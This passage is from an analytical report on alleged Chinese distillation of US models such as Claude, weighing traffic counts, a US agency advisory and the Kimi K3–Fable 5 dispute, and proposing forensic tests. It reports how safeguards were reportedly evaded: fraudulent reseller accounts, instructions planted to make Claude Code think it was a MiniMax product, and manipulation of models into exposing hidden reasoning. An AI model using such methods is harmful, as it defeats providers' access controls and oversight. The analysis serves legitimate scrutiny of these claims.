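Prominent US developers also build products on Chinese open models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026). In March 2026 the American coding company Cursor released Composer 2, which it advertised as close to the best at programming. Fudan University recounts that developers then found the name of a Kimi model in its API responses, and that a co-founder admitted Cursor had started from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Lambert adds that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models. American companies copy each other too. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology.

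These cases support the Chinese claim that the technique is normal, and they show that Chinese models are good enough for American engineers to want them. They don't settle the complaint about access, because Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 for others to download, while Anthropic's terms forbid what the Chinese developers are accused of doing with Claude. The cases also provide little evidence about where the Chinese models got their abilities. Moonshot is one of the companies Anthropic accused, so some of the abilities of the model Cursor downloaded may have come from Claude.

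Composer 2 is more useful as evidence of how much work remains after a developer borrows a model. Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base model, and that the rest went into Cursor's own training. Cursor chose to do that much more training even though it had Kimi's complete weights, which provide much more than anyone can get from Claude's replies. Computing isn't a direct measure of capability, but this fits Lambert's view better than the idea that a follower can get a finished agent by copying.

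### Where the two views part

The more careful people on each side hold fairly similar views. CNAS, a Washington think tank, argues in a 2026 commentary that distilled models gain much of the original's capability at a fraction of the research cost, but it also credits China with "real ingenuity". Lambert thinks copying can save months in some fields. Their remaining disagreements are over four questions of fact.

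1. How much did Chinese developers take? American companies can count only the traffic they detect, and the count alone doesn't separate agent trajectories from routine data cleaning.
2. Does agentic skill transfer through outputs? Lambert expects copied trajectories to give a model some useful first habits. Copying can replace research only if they teach it a good deal more than that.
3. What did Chinese developers still have to build? The more of the training methods, environments and computing systems they had to develop themselves, the less copying can have replaced.
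4. What does the measured gap between US and Chinese models show? A steady lag of a few months is what one would expect from a copier, who has to wait for each new release, but a quick follower doing its own research could produce it too. Lambert doubts that the effect of distillation will be easy to see in the lag at all.

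## What Chinese developers are reported to have taken from US models

Most public figures on the copying come from Anthropic, which released counts in February, June and September 2026. In February it attributed about 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese developers. In September it attributed about 190 million exchanges to five, and nearly all of those exchanges took place between May and July. These counts measure traffic, but what a Chinese model learned also depends on what the exchanges contained and how the developers used them.

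### Anthropic's counts

The figures below come from Anthropic's February post, its June letter to two US senators, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September.

| Developer | Period | Exchanges | Main targets or uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically sensitive questions |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million | Reasoning traces, including from coding sessions |
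| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million | Reasoning traces, answers for its own customers |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | over 28.8 million | Software engineering, agentic reasoning |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million | Reasoning on agentic, software and other long tasks |
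| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million | Cleaning reasoning traces, writing and grading tasks |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 | Coding sessions |

The developers mostly used transfer stations, resellers that pass requests to US models for customers who are not allowed direct access. These resellers spread many customers' requests over thousands of accounts, which makes it hard to tell who sent each one. Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence, using IP addresses, infrastructure and request metadata. It says it traced the metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also found that the timing of the traffic it attributed to MiniMax fitted the company's published product plans.

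MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within a day suggests that it had an automated system for collecting outputs. Anthropic described this evidence but did not publish the logs, so outsiders cannot check the attribution.

In a 10 June letter, Anthropic told Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports, based on a copy of the letter that Bloomberg saw, that the requests to Claude targeted software engineering and agentic reasoning.

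The two Alibaba counts overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. They are also hard to reconcile. The June letter implies about 640,000 exchanges a day. If that count was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after 5 June, at about 2.2 million a day. Either Alibaba more than tripled its daily traffic while Anthropic was raising the matter with the Senate, or Anthropic later traced to Alibaba a lot of traffic it had first missed. The second explanation would mean that early counts can fall far short.

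### What the developers did with the exchanges

Anthropic gave much more detail in September than in February about how Claude's outputs were used in training. It says that Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer, saved the results and converted them into supervised fine-tuning data, and that this data helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Anthropic doesn't explain how it knows which versions were trained on the data. Alibaba released the first Qwen 3.5 models in February, so the exchanges from May to July came too late for those, although earlier requests could have contributed.

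Anthropic reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, gave the customers Claude's replies and kept copies for training. This gave the companies realistic tasks as well as answers. DeepSeek picked out customers using coding harnesses such as Claude Code and OpenCode, so much of what it collected was probably agent work on real software projects. Lambert considers good tasks one of the hardest things to obtain, and this method supplies them almost for free.

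It also makes the counts harder to interpret. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests in one ten-day period, but Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of such exchanges. Some of the traffic may therefore only have served customers.

DeepSeek's Claude traffic in two weeks of July was about 80 times the amount Lambert judged negligible in February, so his assessment is out of date.

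Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu, used Claude for more routine work. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges to it over ten days in June and says most of them were for cleaning reasoning traces that Z.ai had already captured. One useful trace could therefore take several exchanges to produce. Z.ai also had Claude write tasks with solutions and tests, filter training data and judge model outputs. Before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, it built hacking challenges from public data on software flaws, had another US company's best model solve them, and used Claude to grade the answers. According to CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, so the July exchanges can't have helped that version.

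Xiaomi replayed its own customers' coding sessions through Claude. It also had Claude reconstruct the programmers' working environments from the transcripts, and used the results for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The rebuilt environments matter because a model can practise in them, rather than only seeing what another model did in a transcript. Xiaomi's 400,000 exchanges were far fewer than Alibaba's.

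The published counts miss some of the copying, because when a developer buys text that an ordinary user generated, the original request looks like normal use. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who got them from intermediaries between Claude and its users. Anthropic also says MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reseller, which offered only Anthropic and OpenAI models. Anthropic infers that the purpose was to collect customers' exchanges, which is plausible, but MiniMax could also have resold access simply to make money. The counts therefore understate what Chinese developers obtained, though they overstate what those developers trained on.

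Chinese developers are also reported to have used US models for ordinary engineering help. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to work on its infrastructure, model architecture and RL environments. This could speed up Alibaba's research even if it never trained a model on Claude's outputs, so stopping distillation in that narrow sense would not remove the benefit.

### Other US companies and the September advisory

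OpenAI and Google have made similar accusations with less detail. Just Security reports that OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China in February that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to harvest outputs, and that Google's Threat Intelligence Group documented extraction attempts against its Gemini models. In September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Anthropic is less likely to have simply misread its own traffic if several companies describe the same behaviour, but they all compete with the companies they accuse.

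The joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI goes further by listing which US models each of six companies used and for what. The last column lists the advisory's references to agents or software.

| Company | Period | US models named | Agentic or software items |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Twelve Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models | "Agentic functions", one of nine items |
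| Moonshot | Since mid-2025 | Eighteen, including GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5 | Software engineering |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models and GPT-5 | Software engineering |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Claude and Gemini models | Software engineering |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude 4.1 and 4.5 models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | Coding and agentic functions |
| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Chiefly reasoning |

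The Z.ai entry is based on SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which describes the company's target as chain-of-thought reasoning. The StepFun entry is the most directly about agents. The agencies say StepFun, a Shanghai company that gets less attention than the others, used the outputs to improve the coding and agentic functions of its Step 4 model.

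Other entries cover a mix of tasks. DeepSeek's nine items include legal work, question answering and creative writing, and Alibaba's include customer service and creating images and characters. The agencies don't give separate quantities for any of these, so readers can't tell what share of the material was agentic data.

The agencies say MiniMax inserted instructions intended to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product. MiniMax also used Claude Code for its own programming, so its entry again mixes distillation with ordinary use of the tool.

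The advisory isn't a fully independent check on Anthropic's claims. SecureWorld notes that it relies in places on industry disclosures. The advisory's account of MiniMax switching to a new Claude model within 24 hours matches what Anthropic had published months earlier. Its list of Moonshot's targets, as summarised in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, also closely resembles Anthropic's February list. However, the agencies add claims about GPT, Gemini and Grok that Anthropic could not have made from its own logs. They say Beijing was likely aware of the campaigns, but SecureWorld points out that they present no direct evidence that it ordered or coordinated them.

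### Release dates that don't fit

The advisory's list for DeepSeek has a serious problem with dates. It says the company distilled twelve US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. At least eight of those models came out after DeepSeek had released both V3, in December 2024, and R1, on 20 January 2025.

DeepSeek did release later versions under both names, which helps with some of the conflicts:

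| US model | Release | First DeepSeek version that could plausibly have used it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | The original V3 and R1 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 previews | March and April 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.2-Exp, September 2025 |
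| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

OpenAI did not use the names in the two remaining entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano". They probably refer to the small versions of GPT-4.1 from April 2025, which would also fit R1-0528.

The list makes sense if "V3" includes everything up to V3.2. It makes less sense for R1, whose last update came in May 2025, before or within days of the release of five of the US models (Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5). Including later versions also doesn't explain the stated period, because Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 all came out after mid-2025. Most likely, somebody merged several years of findings into one list with the wrong dates. The underlying findings could still be true, but the advisory is poor evidence that the original R1 was distilled from US models.

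The advisory doesn't separate DeepSeek's V3.1 and later models from its earlier ones, which matters for assessing agentic capabilities. The original V3 and R1 were mainly known for general ability and reasoning, and DeepSeek presented V3.1 in August 2025 as its first step toward agents. If Claude outputs did help DeepSeek with agentic work, the effect would most likely appear in V3.1 and later models.

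DeepSeek described R1's training in a paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, along with the reviewers' questions. The company said it trained the base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data, although some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI models. It also told reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. This contradicts the agencies' claim about the original R1 but does not cover later versions. Outsiders can check DeepSeek's statements about its own training data no better than they can check Anthropic's logs.

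The agencies also make smaller errors. They say MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, so the claim can only be about a later model in the M2 series. The list of eighteen models for Moonshot counts one model twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and as Nano Banana, Google's nickname for it. The list also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released with open weights for others to build on.

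### How much text, and what it would cost

Converting exchange counts into tokens makes them more useful, but the result depends heavily on the assumed number of tokens per exchange. The table below uses the range Lambert assumed in Interconnects. In February, Anthropic's list price for its Opus models was \$5 per million input tokens and \$25 per million output tokens.

| | Moonshot and MiniMax, 16.4 million exchanges | Alibaba, 151 million exchanges |
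|---|---|---|
| Tokens, at 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange | 164 to 410 billion | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion |
| Compared with Olmo 3's SFT data (20 billion) | 8 to 20 times | 76 to 189 times |
| Price if every token is output | \$4.1 to \$10.3 million | \$38 to \$94 million |
| Price if every token is input | \$0.8 to \$2.1 million | \$7.6 to \$19 million |

These prices are probably too high. The NSA, CISA and FBI say the companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them, and SecureWorld reports that transfer stations charge a fraction of the official price.

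The comparison with Olmo 3 is less secure than it looks, because an agent's harness sends the whole history again with each request. Take a task that needs 100 exchanges and ends with a trajectory of 50,000 tokens. If the history grows steadily, the average exchange contains about 25,000 tokens, the top of Lambert's range. Adding up all 100 exchanges gives 2.5 million tokens, but there are only 50,000 tokens of different text to train on:

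$$\frac{100 \times 25{,}000}{50{,}000} = 50$$

So counting exchanges would overstate the amount of usable text by a factor of 50. If all of Moonshot's and MiniMax's traffic looked like this, together it would contain 164,000 trajectories and about 8 billion tokens, less than half of Olmo 3's SFT data. Alibaba's would contain about 1.5 million trajectories and 76 billion tokens, nearly four times as much as Olmo 3 used.

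The real traffic surely mixed long agent tasks with single questions, and reasoning requests can produce long replies with little repeated history. But the lower figures seem more realistic for agent work.

Even so, 1.5 million trajectories would be a very large collection. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains in agentic and coding skill from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it has published no numbers.

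The agencies' phrase, "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", covers six companies, at least four US developers and nearly two years. Read literally, it suggests a far smaller total than Lambert's estimate for just two companies and one teacher, and fits the lower figures better. But "billions" can also mean hundreds of billions, and officials may have chosen the phrase to sound large without revealing what they know.

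### Replies and documents from China

The accused companies have said little about these campaigns. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba did not respond to Reuters about the June letter or to the state-run Global Times. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said distillation is widely used to compress models. Three months later, Anthropic also accused SenseTime.

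The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment and that a Chinese embassy spokesman called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. In July, responding to earlier US threats of sanctions, a spokesperson said in the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026) that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and that many US companies distil Chinese models. The complaint about evidence had some merit then, but Anthropic has since published dates, account numbers and descriptions of particular training pipelines. Neither the ministry nor the companies have publicly answered those details.

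Some evidence comes from the Chinese side. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had slowed the company's work, and that it had begun to distil Google and Meta models instead (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). The source is anonymous, and Moonshot did not immediately comment. If the account is right, US models' outputs were useful enough that losing them delayed Moonshot's work, which traffic counts can't show.

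Reuters' review of Chinese documents is the best evidence that Chinese developers have used US models in training, because the people who did the training wrote many of the documents. According to AsiaOne, an April 2025 paper describes how Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to create training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models. The documents also describe companies building software to automate distillation and hiring specialists to prepare the data.

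Very little of this concerns leading agents. In AsiaOne's one agent example, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for groups of agents working together on programming problems, then used the plans to train a smaller model to organise such work. GPT-4o was almost two years old when the paper appeared in February 2026, and a plan for dividing up a task contains much less than a record of an agent completing one. The other examples involve o1 and GPT-4, and the government documents mostly promote small, cheap models for manufacturing.

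The review shows that training on the outputs of US models is a normal and openly discussed practice in China. It doesn't confirm that Alibaba or DeepSeek trained their best agents on Claude's trajectories, and a company would be unlikely to publish a paper about doing that.

### What disclosure would settle the amount

US companies could start by publishing more informative counts. For each campaign, Anthropic could give the number of distinct tasks, the number of tokens after removing repeated history, and the share that were complete agent trajectories. It could also separate requests for demonstrations from those for grading, cleaning and ordinary programming help. It could do all this without revealing how it identifies the accounts.

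An independent laboratory could then test whether a Chinese model was trained on Claude's replies, and it would not need the developer's help, at least if the model is open-weight. Anthropic would give the laboratory two sets of Claude's replies to similar tasks, one that went to the suspected accounts and one that never left the company. If the model consistently gave higher probabilities to the exact wording of the first set than to the second, it had probably been trained on the first set. The test would miss replies that the developer had rewritten and RL tasks for which Claude wrote only the problem. It would also work less well on a model that had gone through a lot of RL after training on the replies.

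Determining how much Chinese developers took from US models would require access to the developers' training records. The most useful disclosure would be a list, for each model, of how many tokens and RL tasks came from each outside model and at which stage of training they were used. An auditor could compare this list with the US companies' logs without showing either side the other's data. To measure how much the material helped, a developer could repeat the later stages of training without it and compare the two models on the same long tasks. DeepSeek, Alibaba and the others may well have run smaller versions of this experiment, because any team that pays for training data wants to know whether it works.

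## The dispute over Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

The accusation about Moonshot's Kimi K3 is much narrower than most accusations against Chinese developers, which cover months of traffic to several US models. US officials say Moonshot trained K3 on Claude Fable 5, which had been public for only about two weeks when K3 came out. K3 is also open-weight, so outsiders can examine the model. The narrow accusation and the open weights make K3 the best available case for checking how much of a Chinese model's agentic capability came from a US model.

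### What Moonshot released

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which no earlier open model had reached, according to Moonshot's launch post. Only some of them work on any one token, about 104 billion according to codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Moonshot built the model for long coding jobs and office work, and reported these results on agentic tests:

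| Test | What the agent does | Kimi K3 | US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Jobs in a command shell | 88.3% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 88.8% |
| SWE-Marathon | Very long programming tasks | 42.0% | Claude Fable 5, 35.0% |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 91.2% | All lower |

The SWE-Marathon result may favor K3 because Fable 5 "hit fallbacks" on 35% of the tasks, according to Moonshot's footnotes, which could have lowered its score. Independent results are still close. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that on two agentic tests of professional work, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on one and was second only to Fable 5 on the other. Moonshot says that K3 trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. K3 was much further behind in government tests of cyberattack ability, scoring 32.2% against an average of 76.2% for the top US models,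 according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

### How the accusation grew

On 22 July, Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot on X of "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of US technology, including Fable 5. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and two other senior officials made similar claims that week, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that the White House had also said Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. If both charges are true, Moonshot still needed a lot of computing power even after distilling Claude, which fits McGuire's view that a rival can copy only part of the training process.

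In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI made the claim about Fable more definite, stating that Moonshot "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3. The agencies don't explain what "significant" means, when the extraction began or how they know which model the data went into.

OpenAI was more cautious at first. On the day of Kratsios's post, its co-founder Greg Brockman told Bloomberg that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT systems. On 30 September, OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes an effort to extract its models' normally hidden reasoning. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning in a readable form, without breaking the encryption or getting into a database.

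*OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI first noticed low-level activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the extraction pattern. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation. OpenAI blames people working on behalf of Moonshot for a "core cluster" of the activity, but says it is unclear whether all the activity is related. It published no technical evidence for the attribution.

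The episode mainly shows that somebody was willing to use thousands of accounts to get hidden reasoning. It adds little to the case about K3, even if OpenAI is right about who did it. The traffic went to OpenAI's models, not to Claude, and peaked more than a week after K3's launch. There were also only 16,000 prompts, compared with the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot between May and July, although a prompt that exposes hidden reasoning is more useful than an ordinary one.

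### K3 calling itself Claude

McGuire says that K3 often identifies itself as Claude when users ask. A model's name for itself comes from its training text or its prompt, so the wrong answer suggests that K3 was trained on a lot of text in which an assistant was called Claude. Training on Claude's replies would have that effect, but so would several other things.

People have posted many conversations with Claude online, and a developer that collects web pages for pretraining will pick these up unless it filters them out. Moonshot could also have trained on the outputs of earlier Claude models, given the exchanges that Anthropic had attributed to it by February. Those models were also called Claude, so the name alone doesn't show that Fable 5 was the source.

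Coding harnesses could also have led K3 to identify as Claude. Moonshot ran K3 in Claude Code for several of its published tests, and Claude Code's standard prompt includes a statement that the model is Claude, whichever model is running. If Moonshot also used this harness during reinforcement learning (RL), that statement would have appeared in K3's input many times, even if K3 was never trained on Claude's outputs.

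Anthropic reported that Moonshot relayed customers' requests to Claude, so some users of Moonshot's hosted service who got the answer "I'm Claude" may have been talking to Claude. Running the downloaded weights with an empty system prompt would rule out both this explanation and the harness's instruction, so that test would provide much stronger evidence than screenshots from the hosted service.

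### Similar style

McGuire also cites "significant linguistic similarities" between K3 and Fable 5. These could be better evidence than the name, because a model is less likely to pick up a style from a few web pages. But Anthropic's models resemble each other, so a model trained on Opus 4.8 would probably also sound somewhat like Fable 5.

The most careful public test concerns Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, not Fable 5. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), researchers began an open-weight model's reasoning with a short excerpt of hidden reasoning they had recovered from Opus or Sol, then let the model continue freely. They compared the result with the model's normal reasoning and with runs that began with an excerpt of its own earlier reasoning. After an Opus excerpt, K3's reasoning became more like that of Opus, and so did the style of its visible answer, which the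 researchers had not touched. A Sol excerpt moved K3's reasoning toward Sol's.

The researchers also measured perplexity, which is how surprised a model is by a text. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i \mid t_{<i})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 3 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among three equally likely tokens. K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 predicted the Opus and Sol reasoning much better than two other open-weight models, Inkling and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

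I would expect these results if Moonshot and Z.ai had trained on reasoning traces from American models. I would also expect them, at least to some extent, if K3 and GLM-5.2 were simply better at predicting competent technical writing. The study describes its findings as "unusual behavioral compatibility" and concludes that they can't establish distillation or memorisation. I consider them moderate evidence of some contact with Claude's reasoning, but almost no evidence about Fable 5.

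It would be much stronger evidence of distillation if K3 resembled Fable 5 in ways that it did not resemble any earlier Claude model. The web contained very little Fable text before July, so K3 could hardly have picked up such a resemblance from web pages in its training data. No official has published a comparison of K3 with both Fable 5 and earlier Claude models.

### Watermarks

Bessent also spoke of "watermarks", which can mean a statistical pattern deliberately put into a model's text or just a telltale sign, such as the wrong name in its output. If he meant the second, his remark adds nothing to the evidence above.

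A deliberate watermark would be much stronger evidence. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice the bias, but someone with the key can count how many tokens fall in the favoured half. In 10,000 tokens of unrelated text, the count should be about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. A count of 5,300 would be six standard deviations too high, which happens by chance about once in a billion tries. A student model trained on enough watermarked text can pick up part of the bias, so the pattern may also appear in its own output.

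If Anthropic used one key for all its models, the watermark pattern would point to Claude but not to a specific Claude model, and watermarked text copied from the web could contribute a little to the pattern. If Anthropic had used a key only for Fable 5, or only for suspected accounts, finding that key's pattern would nearly settle the matter. The advisory's entry on Moonshot doesn't mention a watermark, which would be odd if the government had found one.

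### Were two weeks enough?

Moonshot employee Randy Xian answered the accusation with the calendar. Fable 5 went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, he wrote, so "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS", Shen reports. (Other accounts date the launch to 16 July, probably because of time zones.)

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic attributes 3.4 million Claude exchanges to Moonshot |
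| May to July | Anthropic counts another 23 million |
| 1 July | Fable 5 becomes public, according to Xian |
| 16 July | Moonshot launches K3 |
| 22 July | Kratsios accuses Moonshot |
| 27 July | Moonshot publishes K3's weights and technical report |

Xian's date is for the public release. AI companies often give selected customers or testers earlier access, so somebody outside Anthropic may have used Fable 5 before July. But none of the accusers has shown that Moonshot or one of its resellers had early access, so 1 July is the fairest starting point on current evidence.

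Moonshot could get access to Fable 5 soon after that, even though Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. Moonshot's launch post includes Fable 5 results on long agentic tests, some from its own evaluation and at least one from a third party. Those runs would have produced complete Fable trajectories, but they don't show that Moonshot trained on them, and there were probably too few to matter. A developer can also start collecting a model's outputs within a day of its release, as Anthropic found with MiniMax.

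Xian is right that nobody could train all of K3 in two weeks. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. If Moonshot pretrained K3 on 30 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a model this size, pretraining would take ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips roughly ten weeks at about 30% of their top speed.

But adding data at the end takes far less. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 20 billion tokens, the amount used for Olmo 3, would need

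$$6 \times (1.04 \times 10^{11}) \times (2 \times 10^{10}) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{22}$$

operations. One thousand of the same chips could do that in about twelve hours. K3 is so large that it would run less efficiently, but even at a fifth of the speed the job would take two and a half days.

The supply of Fable data was probably a tighter limit. If Moonshot's 23 million exchanges were spread evenly over May, June and July, about 3.5 million fell in any two weeks. If all of those went to Fable 5 and came from agent tasks of 100 exchanges each, they would make up 35,000 trajectories, or under 2 billion tokens once the history repeated in each exchange is removed. That is enough to change how a model writes and teach it some useful habits, but it is a small amount of data for building most of a leading agent's skill.

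Moonshot also had to finish and test the model before launch, so the real window was shorter than 15 days. But it had until 27 July to publish the weights and could have trained the model further in the meantime. In that case, someone testing the downloaded weights might find Fable data that the launch version never contained.

Xian's reply therefore counts against the claim that Moonshot built K3 by copying Fable 5, but it doesn't refute the advisory's narrower claim that Moonshot used significant Fable data to train K3.

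### What the technical report describes

*Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* points out that Moonshot had not disclosed its training data or methods when K3 launched. The 47-page technical report later described much of the method. According to research notes posted on Hugging Face about the report, Moonshot pretrained the model and extended its context window from 8,000 to a million tokens in four steps. It then ran SFT, trained nine expert models with RL for different kinds of task and levels of effort, and combined their skills in a single model.

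Moonshot calls the last step on-policy distillation, but the term almost certainly doesn't refer to distilling Claude. In this method, the student model makes its own attempts and teacher models score them token by token. An API customer can't get such scores from Claude, so the most likely teachers are Moonshot's own nine experts.

The technical report also describes how Moonshot created tasks and environments for RL, and the company released some of its tools for running agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). A company that had only fine-tuned on Claude's trajectories would have needed little of this. But a list of stages doesn't show who wrote the SFT examples or whether Claude helped write the RL tasks.

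Outside readers have mostly praised K3's architecture and scale, which a rival can't copy from a model's replies. The two main architectural changes came from Moonshot's own recently published research, though that doesn't settle where the training data came from. genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* stresses the model's scale, since most open models had stayed at around a trillion parameters while their developers concentrated on RL and longer reasoning. It also quotes Lambert's verdict that "frontier open-weight models are now real". According to Shen, several AI experts in July called the US accusations "political" or "reckless" and complained that officials had offered no justification. They were right about the lack of published evidence.

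### What the evidence can trace to Claude

The evidence supports a link to Claude in general much better than a link to Fable 5. Anthropic's counts cover months in which Moonshot could have trained on Opus 4.8 and earlier models, and K3's affinity for Opus reasoning is consistent with that. However, the advisory's list of models it says Moonshot distilled omits Opus 4.8 and skips from Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to Fable 5.

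Earlier Claude models may well have supplied examples of planning and tool use for K3's first round of SFT, as well as practice tasks for RL. These examples and tasks could have made K3 a noticeably better agent. The public evidence can't show how much they helped, because the same skills could have come from Moonshot's own RL.

Fable 5 most plausibly contributed something late and limited, such as a final round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It probably doesn't explain K3's ability to keep working through very long tasks. Moonshot says that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the low-level programs that run on the chips. Moonshot gives no dates and clearly stands to benefit from the claim. But if that work began before July, K3 was already a capable agent before Moonshot could have had much Fable data.

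A weakness that Moonshot acknowledges in K3 also points to training on K3's own work. Moonshot warns that K3 can become unstable if a harness drops its earlier reasoning, or if K3 takes over a session that another model began. This suggests that K3 learned mainly from long sessions with the full reasoning included, which Moonshot could generate itself but Claude's API doesn't normally provide. The evidence is fairly weak, since Anthropic says Moonshot was also trying to extract Claude's reasoning.

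### A decisive test

Anthropic could test the Fable claim without Moonshot's help, using the comparison of sent and unsent replies described earlier. K3 offers an unusually good control, because Moonshot had also published the weights of Kimi K2.5 months before Fable 5 came out. Let $A$ be the Fable replies that went to accounts linked to Moonshot before K3's launch, and $B$ be Fable replies to similar tasks that never left Anthropic. If $\ell$ is the average log probability that a model gives to each token, the quantity to measure is

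$$D = [\ell_{K3}(A) - \ell_{K3}(B)] - [\ell_{K2.5}(A) - \ell_{K2.5}(B)]$$

The second bracket corrects for any tendency of set $A$ to be easier to predict. If K3 never trained on those replies, $D$ should be close to zero. A clearly positive value across thousands of replies would be strong evidence that it did. Repeating the test with replies from Opus 4.8 would show whether Moonshot had used the older model instead of Fable 5, or used both. If Anthropic published the two sets of text, anyone able to run K3 could check the result.

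This would establish whether Moonshot used the data, but not how much the data helped. To measure that, an auditor would need a copy of K3 saved at the end of June, before Fable 5 was public. If that version already scored close to 88% on Terminal-Bench and 42% on SWE-Marathon, then Fable 5 added very little to K3's agentic skill. A large jump in July would support the US claim, although the auditor would still have to check what else Moonshot had changed that month. Developers routinely save copies during training, so Moonshot probably has one from that time, along with logs the auditor could use to confirm its date.

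## Whether training on an agent's recorded work produces a capable agent

Controlled experiments can show how much skill an agent gains from training on another agent's trajectories, which traffic counts and Kimi K3's style can't. The researchers know what the student model trained on and can test it before and after. In most published experiments, imitation turned a model that could barely act as an agent into a fairly useful one. But the students were mostly small models, and their tasks were much shorter than the ones leading agents now attempt.

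### Why long tasks are harder to imitate

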